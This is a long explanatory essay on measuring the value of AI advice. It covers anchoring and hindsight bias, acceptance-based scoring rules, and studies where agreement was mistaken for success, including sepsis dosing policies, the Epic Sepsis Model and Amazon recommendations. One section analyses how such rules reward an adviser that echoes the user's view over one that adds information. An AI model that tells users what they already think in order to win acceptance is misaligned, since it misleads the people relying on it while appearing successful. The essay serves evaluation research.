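It would be much easier to ask people later, "Would you have done this anyway?" Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, tested almost exactly this question. They had 88 students guess the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Half guessed before seeing a previous student's guess. The other half saw that guess first, then said what they would have guessed without it.

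If people could accurately set advice aside, both groups would have been equally far from the previous student's guess. The median gap was 55 years for students who guessed before seeing it and 20 years for those who saw it first. In an earlier experiment with the same events and the same adviser, students who were free to use the advice had a median gap of 10 years. Trying to set the advice aside therefore made up less than a quarter of the difference between 10 and 55 years.

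The students also mistook this influence for confirmation. In another experiment, students estimated the probability that the correct year lay within a range around the adviser's guess. Those who had seen the guess before making their own put it at 53.1% on average, compared with 48.1% for those who had guessed first, although both groups had the same information by then. The true figure was 18.5%. Koehler and Beauregard call this the *illusion of confirmation*. It persisted when they first asked students to rate how much the other guess had influenced them. The adviser was a fellow student rather than an AI, but a machine's answer would probably be no easier to set aside.

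Recollection is even less reliable once people know how a case turned out. They tend to overestimate how likely the outcome was, an effect called *hindsight bias*. Bernstein (2011) describes it as giving an illusion of understanding the past. Lehner and Yeo expect it to distort judgments about AI in particular. Looking back, experts may feel sure that they would have avoided an error the AI led a clinician to make, or that they would have found something they would in fact have missed without the AI. Both misjudgments make the AI's contribution look smaller than it was.

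Lehner and Yeo cite a malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist missed while working without AI. Expert witnesses for the defence argued that the cancer was visible on the original image only to someone who already knew where it was. The plaintiff still won more than $800,000. A cancer may look just as obvious to the reporting radiologist after an AI has marked it.

Sometimes people have no initial judgment to remember. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Many of those who answered with the AI's help would probably have had no answer of their own, so they did not independently agree with the AI.

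### What each kind of record can show

Most researchers in this field record participants' initial judgments. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before seeing the advice, at least in part of the study. When a tool shows the recommendation at the start, its logs contain only the recommendation and the final decision.

An experiment with all three pieces of information can show how much each one adds. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one part, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their answer. They switched in 43.6% of these cases. The table scales the results to 1,000 decisions and gives the range of contributions consistent with each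 kind of record if the other information were missing.

| Record | What it contains | AI's net contribution, in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | 932 right, 68 wrong | Between −68 and +932 |
| Recommendation and final decision | 913 matched the AI (885 right, 28 wrong) and 87 did not | Between −28 and +885 |
| Initial judgment, recommendation and final decision | 846 matched the AI from the start and 67 were switches (58 corrected an error, 9 introduced one) | +49 |

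All three rows require knowing which answers were right. With only the recommendation and the final decision, each of the 885 correct matches could be an error that the AI prevented or an answer the person would have given anyway. Each of the 28 wrong matches could be the AI's fault or the person's own mistake. The range in that row also assumes that the AI never pushed anyone away from its own answer. People's later claims about what they would have done narrow the range only if one trusts those claims. A comparison group without advice can narrow it for the average case, but not for any particular decision.

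The accuracy of the +49 depends on people making their initial judgments before they see the recommendation, and as carefully as they would if no AI were available. It also helps that a pair of photographs has a correct answer whatever the participant decides, whereas in Emma's treatment the result of the other drug stays unknown.

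## Why can repeating the user's view score higher than better advice?

Many scoring rules give an adviser points only when the person accepts its recommendation. People rarely refuse a recommendation to do what they had already chosen, so an adviser that repeats their view gets nearly all the available points. An adviser that contradicts them gets points only if it changes their minds.

A worked example with two advisers shows how large this effect can be. An *echoing adviser* always recommends the decision-maker's initial judgment, while an *informative adviser* makes recommendations that carry information the decision-maker lacks. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, treat withholding advice as equivalent to recommending the expert's initial judgment, since both leave the decision unchanged. The decision-maker would therefore get the same results with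 the echoing adviser as alone.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose a person makes 1,000 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, and would get 700 right without advice. The informative adviser is right in 800, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, so both are right in 560 cases (70% of 800). When they disagree, the person switches in 40% of the cases where the adviser is right and in 20% of those where it is wrong. When they agree, the person keeps the shared answer.

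| Who is right at the start? | Cases | Do they agree? | Switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | Yes | 0 | 560 |
| Only the person | 140 | No | 28 | 112 |
| Only the adviser | 240 | No | 96 | 96 |
| Neither | 60 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 agreements | 124 | 768 |

The informative adviser raises the number of right decisions from 700 to 768. The general formula in *Beyond AI advice* for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser also gives 76.8% for these inputs. The next table shows both advisers' scores under four plausible rules.

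| Scoring rule | Informative adviser | Echoing adviser | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 744 | 1,000 | Echoing |
| Accepted and successful | 656 | 700 | Echoing |
| Final outcome, whether or not accepted | 768 | 700 | Informative |
| Success rate among accepted cases | 88% | 70% | Informative |

Counting acceptances and counting accepted successes are both *acceptance-gated rewards*, which are given only when the person accepts the recommendation, with or without a check of the outcome. Counting acceptances unsurprisingly favours the echo. Counting accepted successes also puts the echo 44 points ahead of an adviser that adds 68 right decisions, even though requiring a good result makes this reward look much safer.

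The reversal comes from the 380 disagreements. The echoing adviser gets 140 points from them, one for each case where the person was right from the start. The informative adviser gets only 96, from the cases where it corrected a mistake. The person rightly overrode it in another 112 cases, but the rule gives it no points for those good decisions.

Echoing can score higher when the reward depends on the person accepting the advice. If every good final decision earned a point, whether or not the person accepted the advice, the informative adviser would win by 68 points, exactly its total contribution.

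### When the ranking goes wrong

Let *b* be the number of cases in which only the adviser is right and *c* the number in which only the person is right. Let *f* be the share of the *b* cases in which the person switches, and *g* the share of the *c* cases. The adviser corrects *bf* mistakes and introduces *cg* new ones, so the true gain is

*bf* − *cg*,

or 96 − 28 = 68 in the example.

Now let *a* be the number of cases in which both are right. Counting accepted successes gives the informative adviser *a* + *bf* points and the echoing adviser *a* + *c*. The echo scores higher whenever *bf* is less than *c*. The rule therefore ranks a helpful adviser below the echo whenever

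*cg* < *bf* < *c*.

In the example, 28 < 96 < 140. The condition also holds with more than two options, as long as the person always ends up with either the initial judgment or the recommendation. The two can then differ and both be wrong, but those cases earn no points whichever one the person chooses.

Many helpful advisers fail to beat the echo on accepted successes, but any adviser that does beat it is helpful. If *bf* is greater than *c*, it must also be greater than *cg*, because *g* cannot exceed 100%.

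The same algebra applies to a single recommendation. Suppose the adviser knows what the person thinks and is 65% sure that the person is wrong. Agreeing has a 35% chance of earning a point. Contradicting the person earns a point only if the adviser is right and the person switches, and the chance of that is 65% × 40% = 26%. Contradicting would score higher only if the adviser were more than 1/(1 + *f*) = 71% sure. If the score counted every good final decision, contradicting this person would score higher whenever the adviser was more than one-third sure, because the person adopts right corrections twice as often as wrong ones.

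Researchers already use versions of *f* and *g*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures "relative positive AI reliance", which corresponds to *f*, and "relative positive self-reliance", which corresponds to 1 − *g*. It also measures accuracy when the person and the AI initially disagree. In the example, that accuracy would be 55% (208 of 380), compared with 37% for the person alone on the same cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two reliance measures. An echoing adviser never disagrees with the person, so it gets no score on any of these measures, rather than a perfect one.

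### How often does the condition hold?

The condition holds on average in the data that *Beyond AI advice* assembled, which cover more than 41,000 decisions in 10 datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13%, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Per 100 decisions, *bf* is about 7, *cg* is about 3 and *c* is 13. The AI's advice helped, but an echoing adviser would have had about six more accepted successes per 100. These figures are averages, so the condition may fail in some datasets, and they are partly estimated by comparing separate groups with and without advice.

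It clearly fails in a study of ear diagnosis by Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen clinicians each diagnosed 100 images, first alone and then three months later with an AI that was right on 95 of them. The AI's answer differed from the clinician's first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 readings. Clinicians took the AI's answer in 395 of these, and it was correct in 379 of those. The clinician had been right and the AI wrong in at most 46 readings. With *bf* at 379 and *c* no higher than 46, counting accepted successes would rank this AI far above an echo. Some of the improvement may have come from learning or memory, because every clinician did the readings in the same order, but only a very large effect would reverse the ranking.

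In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the AI had 885 accepted successes per 1,000 decisions. An echo would have had 883, the number that participants got right alone. The AI added a net 49 right decisions, but under the rule it would have scored only two more than an echo.

The risk is therefore greatest when users are fairly good at the task, the adviser is only moderately better, and people seldom switch. It also depends on how much their mistakes overlap. The example treats these mistakes as independent, but *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a proposal for combining human and machine decisions, emphasises that they can be correlated. Suppose the person and the adviser are still right in 700 and 800 cases respectively, but both are right in 660. Only the person is right in 40, only the adviser in 140, and neither in 160. With the same switch rates, the informative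 adviser gets 716 accepted successes, compared with 700 for the echo. It now scores higher because there are fewer cases in which only the person is right, even though its true gain has fallen from 68 to 48.

### Why accepted advice looks so successful

Comparing accepted with overridden advice overstates how much the informative adviser helps. In the example, the person made the right decision in 656 of the 744 cases where they accepted the advice (88%) and in 112 of the 256 cases where they overrode it (44%). The gap is 44 percentage points, but the advice raised accuracy by only 6.8 points.

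The gap would exist even if the person never read the advice. Alone, the person is right in 560 of the 620 cases where the adviser agrees (90%) and in 140 of the 380 where it doesn't (37%). If the person ignored every recommendation, "accepted" advice would succeed 53 points more often than "overridden" advice, even though the advice contributed nothing. Reading the advice narrows the gap because the person corrects some mistaken initial judgments.

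The cases where the adviser agrees with the person tend to be ones the person was going to get right anyway. This is partly because some cases are easy for everybody. Suppose that in half of the 1,000 cases, the person is right 90% of the time and the adviser is always right. In the other half, the person is right 50% of the time and the adviser 60%, independently of each other. Their overall accuracy is the same as before, but easy cases now make up 64% of the agreements and only 17% of the disagreements. Difficulty is therefore a *confounder*, something that affects both of the quantities a researcher is comparing and so creates a link between them. Here it affects both whether the advice matches the decision and whether the decision succeeds.

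*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) shows this pattern in people and language models choosing between two offensive posts in a content-moderation task. Models matched the human choice 51% to 63% of the time on the fifth of pairs that took them the most reasoning, which were mostly difficult, and 75% to 95% of the time on the fifth that took the least. Because the task had no correct answers, this shows that agreement is more common in easy cases, but not that decisions succeed more often in them.

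Adjusting for difficulty helps, but it is not enough. In the hard half of the cases just described, a person who ignores the advice is right in 60% of the agreements and 40% of the disagreements. The gap is still 20 points among these equally hard cases, down from 52 for both halves together. It remains because a second, independent opinion is evidence about who is right, even if nobody looks at it.

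Even when advice is randomly assigned, an analysis of only the accepted cases can be biased. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against selecting data on anything the treatment could have affected. Advice can affect acceptance, because people accept or override it only after seeing it. Cases in which people accepted advice may therefore differ in many ways from cases in which people received none.

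In the example, the person was already right before seeing any advice in 560 of the informative adviser's 656 accepted successes (85%). *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, found a similar share. The examiner had already been right in 629 of the 715 readings (88%) where both the AI and the final diagnosis were correct.

Counting accepted mistakes can mislead in the same way. The person accepted 88 wrong recommendations from the informative adviser but would have made 60 of those mistakes alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this directly by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but showing them in only some. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in an estimated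 56% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 39% where the doctor couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### Rewarding success among accepted cases

The success rate among accepted cases ranks the two advisers correctly in the example, but it is an unreliable measure. An informative adviser that everyone ignored would score 90%, higher than one that people listened to. Harmful advice can also score well. If the person switched in 10% of the cases where the adviser was right and 30% of those where it was wrong, the advice would correct 24 mistakes and cause 42 new ones. The success rate among accepted cases would still be 85%, compared with 70% for the echo.

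*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) describes how a learning algorithm can go wrong this way. The algorithm recommends treatments to patients and gradually favours the recommendations that earn the highest rewards. In one scenario, rich and healthy patients take a treatment whatever the algorithm recommends, while poorer and sicker patients take it only if it is recommended. The treatment lowers wellbeing from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0 to −0.25 for the poor.

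Suppose there are equal numbers of rich and poor patients. If the algorithm learns only from patients who followed its advice, "take it" scores an average of 0.25, because the rich patients' good health outweighs the harm. "Don't take it" scores 0, because only the poor patients follow that advice. The algorithm learns to recommend a harmful treatment because the rich patients, who would have taken it anyway, raise the average score for "take it".

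If the algorithm instead learns from every patient's outcome, whether or not they complied, "take it" earns 0.25 and "don't take it" earns 0.375, so it correctly learns to recommend "don't take it". Della Penna and colleagues prove that this approach keeps the usual guarantees for such algorithms, under which the average shortfall from the best fixed recommendation shrinks towards zero. They find no such guarantee for learning only from patients who followed the advice.

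Even final outcomes can mislead if the advisers work on different cases. If a team is right in 80% of its cases without help, an adviser that echoes the team would score 800, beating the informative adviser's 768 despite adding nothing. Both advisers need to face the same cases, or cases that are similar on average.

Staying silent can also score higher for a legitimate reason. Wolczynski and colleagues account for the time and effort that experts spend resolving contradictory advice. The informative adviser causes 380 disagreements and adds 68 right decisions, so it breaks even if dealing with 5.6 disagreements is as bad as making one wrong decision. If disagreements are more burdensome than that, the person would be better off without this adviser. A good adviser might speak up only when the likely benefit justifies the interruption.

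### What happens when people rarely switch

In the next table, both sets of initial answers are the same as in the original example, and only the switch rates vary. The second column shows the true gain. An adviser that repeats the user's view would score 700 for accepted successes in every row.

| Switch rate when adviser is right / wrong | True gain | Accepted and successful | Success among accepted | Success among overridden |
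|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0 | 560 | 90% | 37% |
| 10% / 5% | 17 | 584 | 90% | 38% |
| 20% / 10% | 34 | 608 | 89% | 40% |
| 40% / 20% | 68 | 656 | 88% | 44% |
| 60% / 30% | 102 | 704 | 87% | 51% |
| 80% / 40% | 136 | 752 | 87% | 64% |
| 100% / 100% | 100 | 800 | 80% | No overrides |

As switching becomes rarer, good advice has less chance to affect the outcome. At switch rates of 10% and 5%, the informative adviser adds only 17 right decisions per 1,000, a quarter of its original gain. An evaluator would need about 16 times as many cases to detect this smaller gain as reliably. Meanwhile, the echo's misleading lead in accepted successes grows from 44 to 116.

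The informative adviser scores higher than the echo only when the person accepts more than 58% of its right corrections (140 divided by 240). Reported switch rates fall both above and below that. The average switch rate in *Beyond AI advice* was 34% when the AI was right, while the clinicians in the ear study switched in 79% of all disagreements. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in the specialist meetings that plan cancer treatment, found only one study that reported how often the specialists switched. In that study, they changed their recommendation in about half of the cases where the AI disagreed.

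An adviser can also raise its count of accepted successes by becoming more persuasive, whether its advice is right or wrong. The bottom row of the table has the highest count, 800, because the person follows all the advice. The row above it has a larger true gain because that person rejects most of the wrong advice. Counting accepted successes ignores the right answers that people abandon, so it favours following all advice over judging which advice to follow.

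The two switch rates often rise together. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared interfaces for presenting AI advice and found that the choice of interface changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. With one interface, people followed 68% of right advice and overrode 44% of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% and overrode 35%. Final accuracy was still higher with the second interface, because the AI was right three times out of four.

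*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models the simplest version of this, in which people follow the algorithm with a fixed probability and otherwise do what they would have done without it. If that probability is the same for right and wrong advice, the informative adviser's gain is 100 right decisions multiplied by the probability, or 10 decisions at 10%. The paper cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of an algorithm's recommendations, so an adviser's designers cannot assume that people will usually act on its recommendations.

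Counting every outcome avoids the bias towards echoing, but learning is slow when most people ignore the advice. Della Penna and colleagues therefore combined this approach with data on who complied. In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, their best combined method saved 9.2 more lives than random treatment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that did not use compliance data.

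## Where has agreement been mistaken for success in real records?

Researchers and companies have mistaken agreement for success in records of intensive care, hospital alerts and online shopping. In all three, a measure that seemed to show the value of a system's output also counted what doctors or shoppers would have done anyway.

### Doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Doctors disagree on how much of each to give and when. Several teams have therefore tried *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm searches for the sequence of choices that earns the most reward. Here, it gains reward when a patient survives and loses reward when a patient dies.

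Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, applied this method to 17,898 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and allowed five dose levels for each treatment. The algorithm produced a *policy*, a rule that recommends doses based on the patient's condition. They estimated that the policy could lower the hospital death rate from 13.7% by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points.

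As a further check, they plotted the death rate against the gap between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the doctor gave. Most of the plots had a rough U shape, with deaths lowest where the gap was zero and rising as it widened. They read the low point as "indicating the validity of the learned policy". For one version of the policy, deaths fell as the gap in fluid doses grew, and they concluded that this version had learned less about fluids.

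The doctors in these records chose every dose without seeing a recommendation from the policy. The policy could therefore have made a difference only where its dose differed from the doctor's, and the records don't show what its dose would have done in those cases. This weakens the argument that if patients do best when doctors happen to give the recommended dose, doctors should give it more often.

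The curve could still be indirect evidence for the policy, but only if patients at zero gap, whose doctors happened to choose the recommended dose, were as ill as patients elsewhere on the curve. Higher survival at zero gap would then be a reason to trust the policy.

### The same curve from useless policies

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly that condition can fail. Matthieu Komorowski and Leo Celi had worked on both this paper and the 2017 paper. Using 19,275 patients with sepsis from the same database, the team drew the curve for a learned policy and got the familiar U. They got similar curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, all three curves were indistinguishable.

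The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is just the dose the doctor gave. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so deaths rise with the gap.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no vasopressor and have a 10% death rate. Another 300 receive a low dose and 20% of them die, while 100 receive a high dose and 50% die. A policy of never giving the drug matches what doctors did for the first 600 patients. The death rate is 10% among patients whose treatment matched the policy and 27.5% among the rest, but following the policy would mean withholding the drug from the 400 patients who needed it most.

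The random policy gives a similar curve because of how the researchers grouped the doses. One group was no drug, and the other four each held a quarter of the doses that doctors had given. Most doses were small and a few were very large. The typical doses in the three lower quarters all sit close to zero on an axis long enough to show the largest. A random policy picks no drug or a dose from one of those three quarters four times out of five, so its curve looks much like the curve for no treatment. Most of the learned policy's recommendations were also too small to matter on that scale.

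Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots, but they found a related problem in a more formal method, *importance sampling*. This method estimates how well a policy would do by giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. If the policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient drops out of the estimate the first time the doctor gives a different dose. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 remained for the learned policy. Their stays in intensive care averaged 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for patients generally. Under one version of the method, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy, because only untreated patients stayed in the sample and they were at lower risk.

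### The AI Clinician

Later in 2018, Komorowski, Celi and three colleagues published the "AI Clinician" in *Nature Medicine*, which also recommended fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. They trained it on MIMIC-III, tested it on a second, larger database from Philips Healthcare, and again plotted deaths against the dose gap. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021), the team learned a policy for each of 500 ways of grouping patients and used importance sampling to choose among them. Importance sampling depends on agreement with doctors, so such agreement helped to select the system as well as to present it.

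Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that the curves ignore differences between patients. Someone who received 800 ml more fluid than the AI Clinician recommended may have been sicker to begin with. The curves also differed between the two databases. In MIMIC-III, patients who received much less fluid than recommended died at nearly double the rate, while in the Philips data the death rate was not visibly different for shortfalls of up to 1.2 litres. In most of the 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' actual practice, a result they said "does not pass the smell test".

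They also built their own version of the system and showed that it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this version used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The reply seems right on this point, since one patient's chart from the rebuilt version is weak evidence about the original.

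The reply is less convincing about the no-drug policy. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for that policy discards everyone who received a drug and so covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's score couldn't have the same flaw, because the system recommends higher doses of vasopressors on average than doctors gave. The higher doses show that the AI Clinician differs from a no-drug policy, but not that the patients whose doctors happened to match its recommendations were as ill as the others. Importance sampling can adjust for illness only as far as the system's 750 patient categories capture whatever influenced both the doctors' doses and the patients' survival.

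Komorowski and colleagues attributed the difference between the two databases' curves partly to noise, since the MIMIC-III test set had 3,417 patients and the Philips set had 80,257. They added that doctors don't know whether restricting fluids harms patients with sepsis. They also pointed out that their figure averages the gaps for each patient, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. The curves looked different when they added up the absolute gaps instead, but those totals grow with every hour of treatment, so they may partly reflect how long patients stayed. Their discussion of the curves doesn't answer the objection about sicker patients. They do call the AI Clinician a proof of concept and say that it needs testing on new patients in clinical trials before anyone uses it.

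### How researchers use agreement now

Researchers still use the U-curve, with more safeguards. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 11,378 intensive-care patients to recommend calories, protein and water for tube feeding. Deaths were lowest where doctors' choices were close to the policy's recommendations. Those patients might simply have been healthier, so Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, weight and a standard score of organ failure. They also repeated the analysis for three comparison policies and stated that records of past treatment cannot establish causation.

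Their regression measures the average distance between the doctors' choices and each policy's recommendations, in dose levels from 1 to 4. The odds ratios below are converted from its coefficients, and a ratio above 1 means more deaths when doctors were further from the policy.

| Policy | Odds of death for each extra level of distance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| DeepEN | 2.9 (2.0 to 4.3) |
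| Feeding guidelines | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.8) |
| Random doses | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.5) |
| Imitation of doctors | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.8) |

Tan and colleagues take the contrast between DeepEN and random doses as a sign that DeepEN learned something relevant to survival. The last row is a reason for caution. The imitation policy predicts what doctors usually do, and patients died *less* often when their doctors strayed from it. If we interpreted this the same way as the DeepEN result, it would mean that doctors should avoid doing what they usually do. Yet Tan and colleagues' separate estimate of mortality is nearly the same for the imitation policy (22.6%) as for the doctors (22.8%). A more likely explanation is that distance from a policy partly reflects what kind of patient the doctor was treating, even after the adjustments.

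The comparison with a random policy is also easy to pass. On average, a random recommendation is about 1.5 levels away from the lowest or highest dose and about 1 level away from the middle ones. Distance from the random policy therefore mostly shows whether doctors chose extreme doses, and would not reveal a pattern in which sicker patients got less food. A policy that always recommended the lowest dose, like Gottesman and colleagues' no-treatment policy, would have been a harder test.

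More fundamentally, a random policy is the wrong comparison because it has learned nothing from the deaths. A policy trained to avoid deaths may learn to differ from doctors wherever patients tend to die, whether or not the treatment caused the deaths. In sepsis work by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With no examples of withholding treatment, the algorithm rated that untried option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

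A policy like that agrees with doctors about patients who will live and disagrees about those who will die, so it would produce a good U-curve without saving anyone. Tan and colleagues report that DeepEN tends to agree with doctors in lower-risk situations and to differ more in higher-risk ones, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. However, they trained it with a penalty on options that are rare in the records, which should limit the problem.

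*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) uses agreement with doctors' doses to compare two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives, both trained on records from a set of 47,144 intensive-care stays. One policy aimed to reduce only pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients died slightly more often when their doctors' doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and less often when the doses were closer to the joint policy (−0.316).

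Romero-Hernández and Camara suggest that valuing survival makes a policy safer. But they also found that the pain-only policy tended to reinforce the doses doctors give to patients with many other illnesses, while the joint policy moved further from doctors' doses as patients' other illnesses increased. Patients with more illnesses are more likely to die under either policy, which alone could make one correlation positive and the other negative, even if the doses made no difference. They acknowledge that these are associations rather than effects.

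### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

In the dosing records, researchers compared a policy with doctors' judgments after the fact, but a prediction model can also take such judgments as input. The Epic Sepsis Model uses hospital patients' electronic records to calculate a risk score every 20 minutes, so that staff can catch sepsis early. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* cites a company statement that Epic's record software serves 54% of patients in the United States.

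Researchers usually test sepsis prediction models on predictions made before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often suspect sepsis before then. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can indicate poor oxygen supply) as signs that doctors already had a plan. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

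For each stay, the researchers took the model's highest score up to a chosen cut-off. They calculated how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. This figure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and guessing would give 0.50. The table also shows how many of the patients the model flagged at the hospital's own alert threshold had sepsis.

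| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | 5.9% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so at the last cut-off a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases at some point in the stay, but only 20% before the first of these orders.

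The model's score can reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. For example, a doctor notices that a patient looks unwell and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. These orders enter the electronic record and are strong evidence that someone suspects sepsis. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so the doctor's decision can raise the score. When the patient later meets the formal criteria, the evaluation counts the score as an early and correct warning. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, told the university that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

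Another possible explanation is that the model has less data to work with early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the criteria to 0.51 before any of the four orders. The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model is a fair guide, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from the earlier and harder task, and the remaining 0.06 came from losing access to doctors' decisions.

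The strictest cut-off may also be somewhat unfair, because doctors order antibiotics for many infections that aren't sepsis. In a quarter of the sepsis cases with an antibiotic order, the order came at least 11 hours before the patient met the criteria. The doctor could still have learned something from a warning during those hours. But Kamran and colleagues cite earlier evidence on the model's effects that is also discouraging, including one team's finding that patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

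Whatever the exact split, 0.87 is the wrong figure for anyone deciding whether to buy an early warning system, because it includes scores calculated after the patient had already met the criteria for sepsis.

### Clicks on Amazon

Online shops often count a click on a recommendation as a success for the system that made it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who visits Amazon to buy winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper may have already wanted a hat and would otherwise have searched for one. They call this a *convenience click*, because the recommendation only made the hat easier to reach.

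Clicks on products that shoppers would have chosen anyway are probably common, because Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list pairs products that the same people tend to want. What a shopper already wants therefore influences both which products appear on the list and which ones the shopper clicks.

The most direct way to find the share of clicks that recommendations cause is to switch them off for some shoppers at random, but only the company running the site can do that. Sharma and colleagues instead used browsing logs from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them. The logs covered 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. The web addresses in them showed whether each visit came from a recommendation or from elsewhere, such as a search.

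The researchers looked for shocks, which they defined as days when a product got at least five times its usual traffic and at least five times the previous day's. An author's television appearance can cause such a shock for a book. They kept a shock only if direct visits to the products recommended on that page stayed fairly steady. For example, if a page for gloves recommended a hat and direct visits to the hat's page held steady, they reasoned that interest in hats hadn't changed, so any extra clicks from the gloves page to the hat must have come from the recommendation. This left about 4,300 shocks.

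Suppose the gloves page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to the hat. One day, 1,000 extra visitors arrive and the number of clicks rises by 30, while direct visits to the hat stay the same. The causal click rate is the extra clicks divided by the extra visits:

30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%.

At this rate, recommendations cause 3 of the 12 daily clicks from the usual 100 visitors. The other 9, or 75%, would have happened anyway.

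These visitor numbers are invented, but they lead to the study's estimates. The causal click rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have reached the same products without them. Recommendations accounted for about 30% of visits in the logs, so if the result holds for all of them, they caused only about 8% of visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping site with 600,000 users, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%.

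The estimate mainly assumes that steady direct traffic to the hat means steady interest in it, and that people who arrive during a shock click on recommendations about as readily as regular visitors with no prior interest in the hat. If a crowd comes for one much-discussed book and leaves, the method will understate the effect of recommendations on ordinary shoppers. Price cuts could do the same by making the recommended products look expensive. Sharma and colleagues found no noticeable price changes in 30 products they checked by hand, and leaving out the holiday season made no significant difference.

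The products were also unusually popular, and e-books were over-represented. Requiring steady direct traffic favoured recommended products that attracted less interest, which would lower the click rate. But the method treats all of a page's usual visitors as people the recommendation could influence, which makes the caused share look larger. It also considers one product page at a time, whereas if Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would probably search more and find many of the products themselves.

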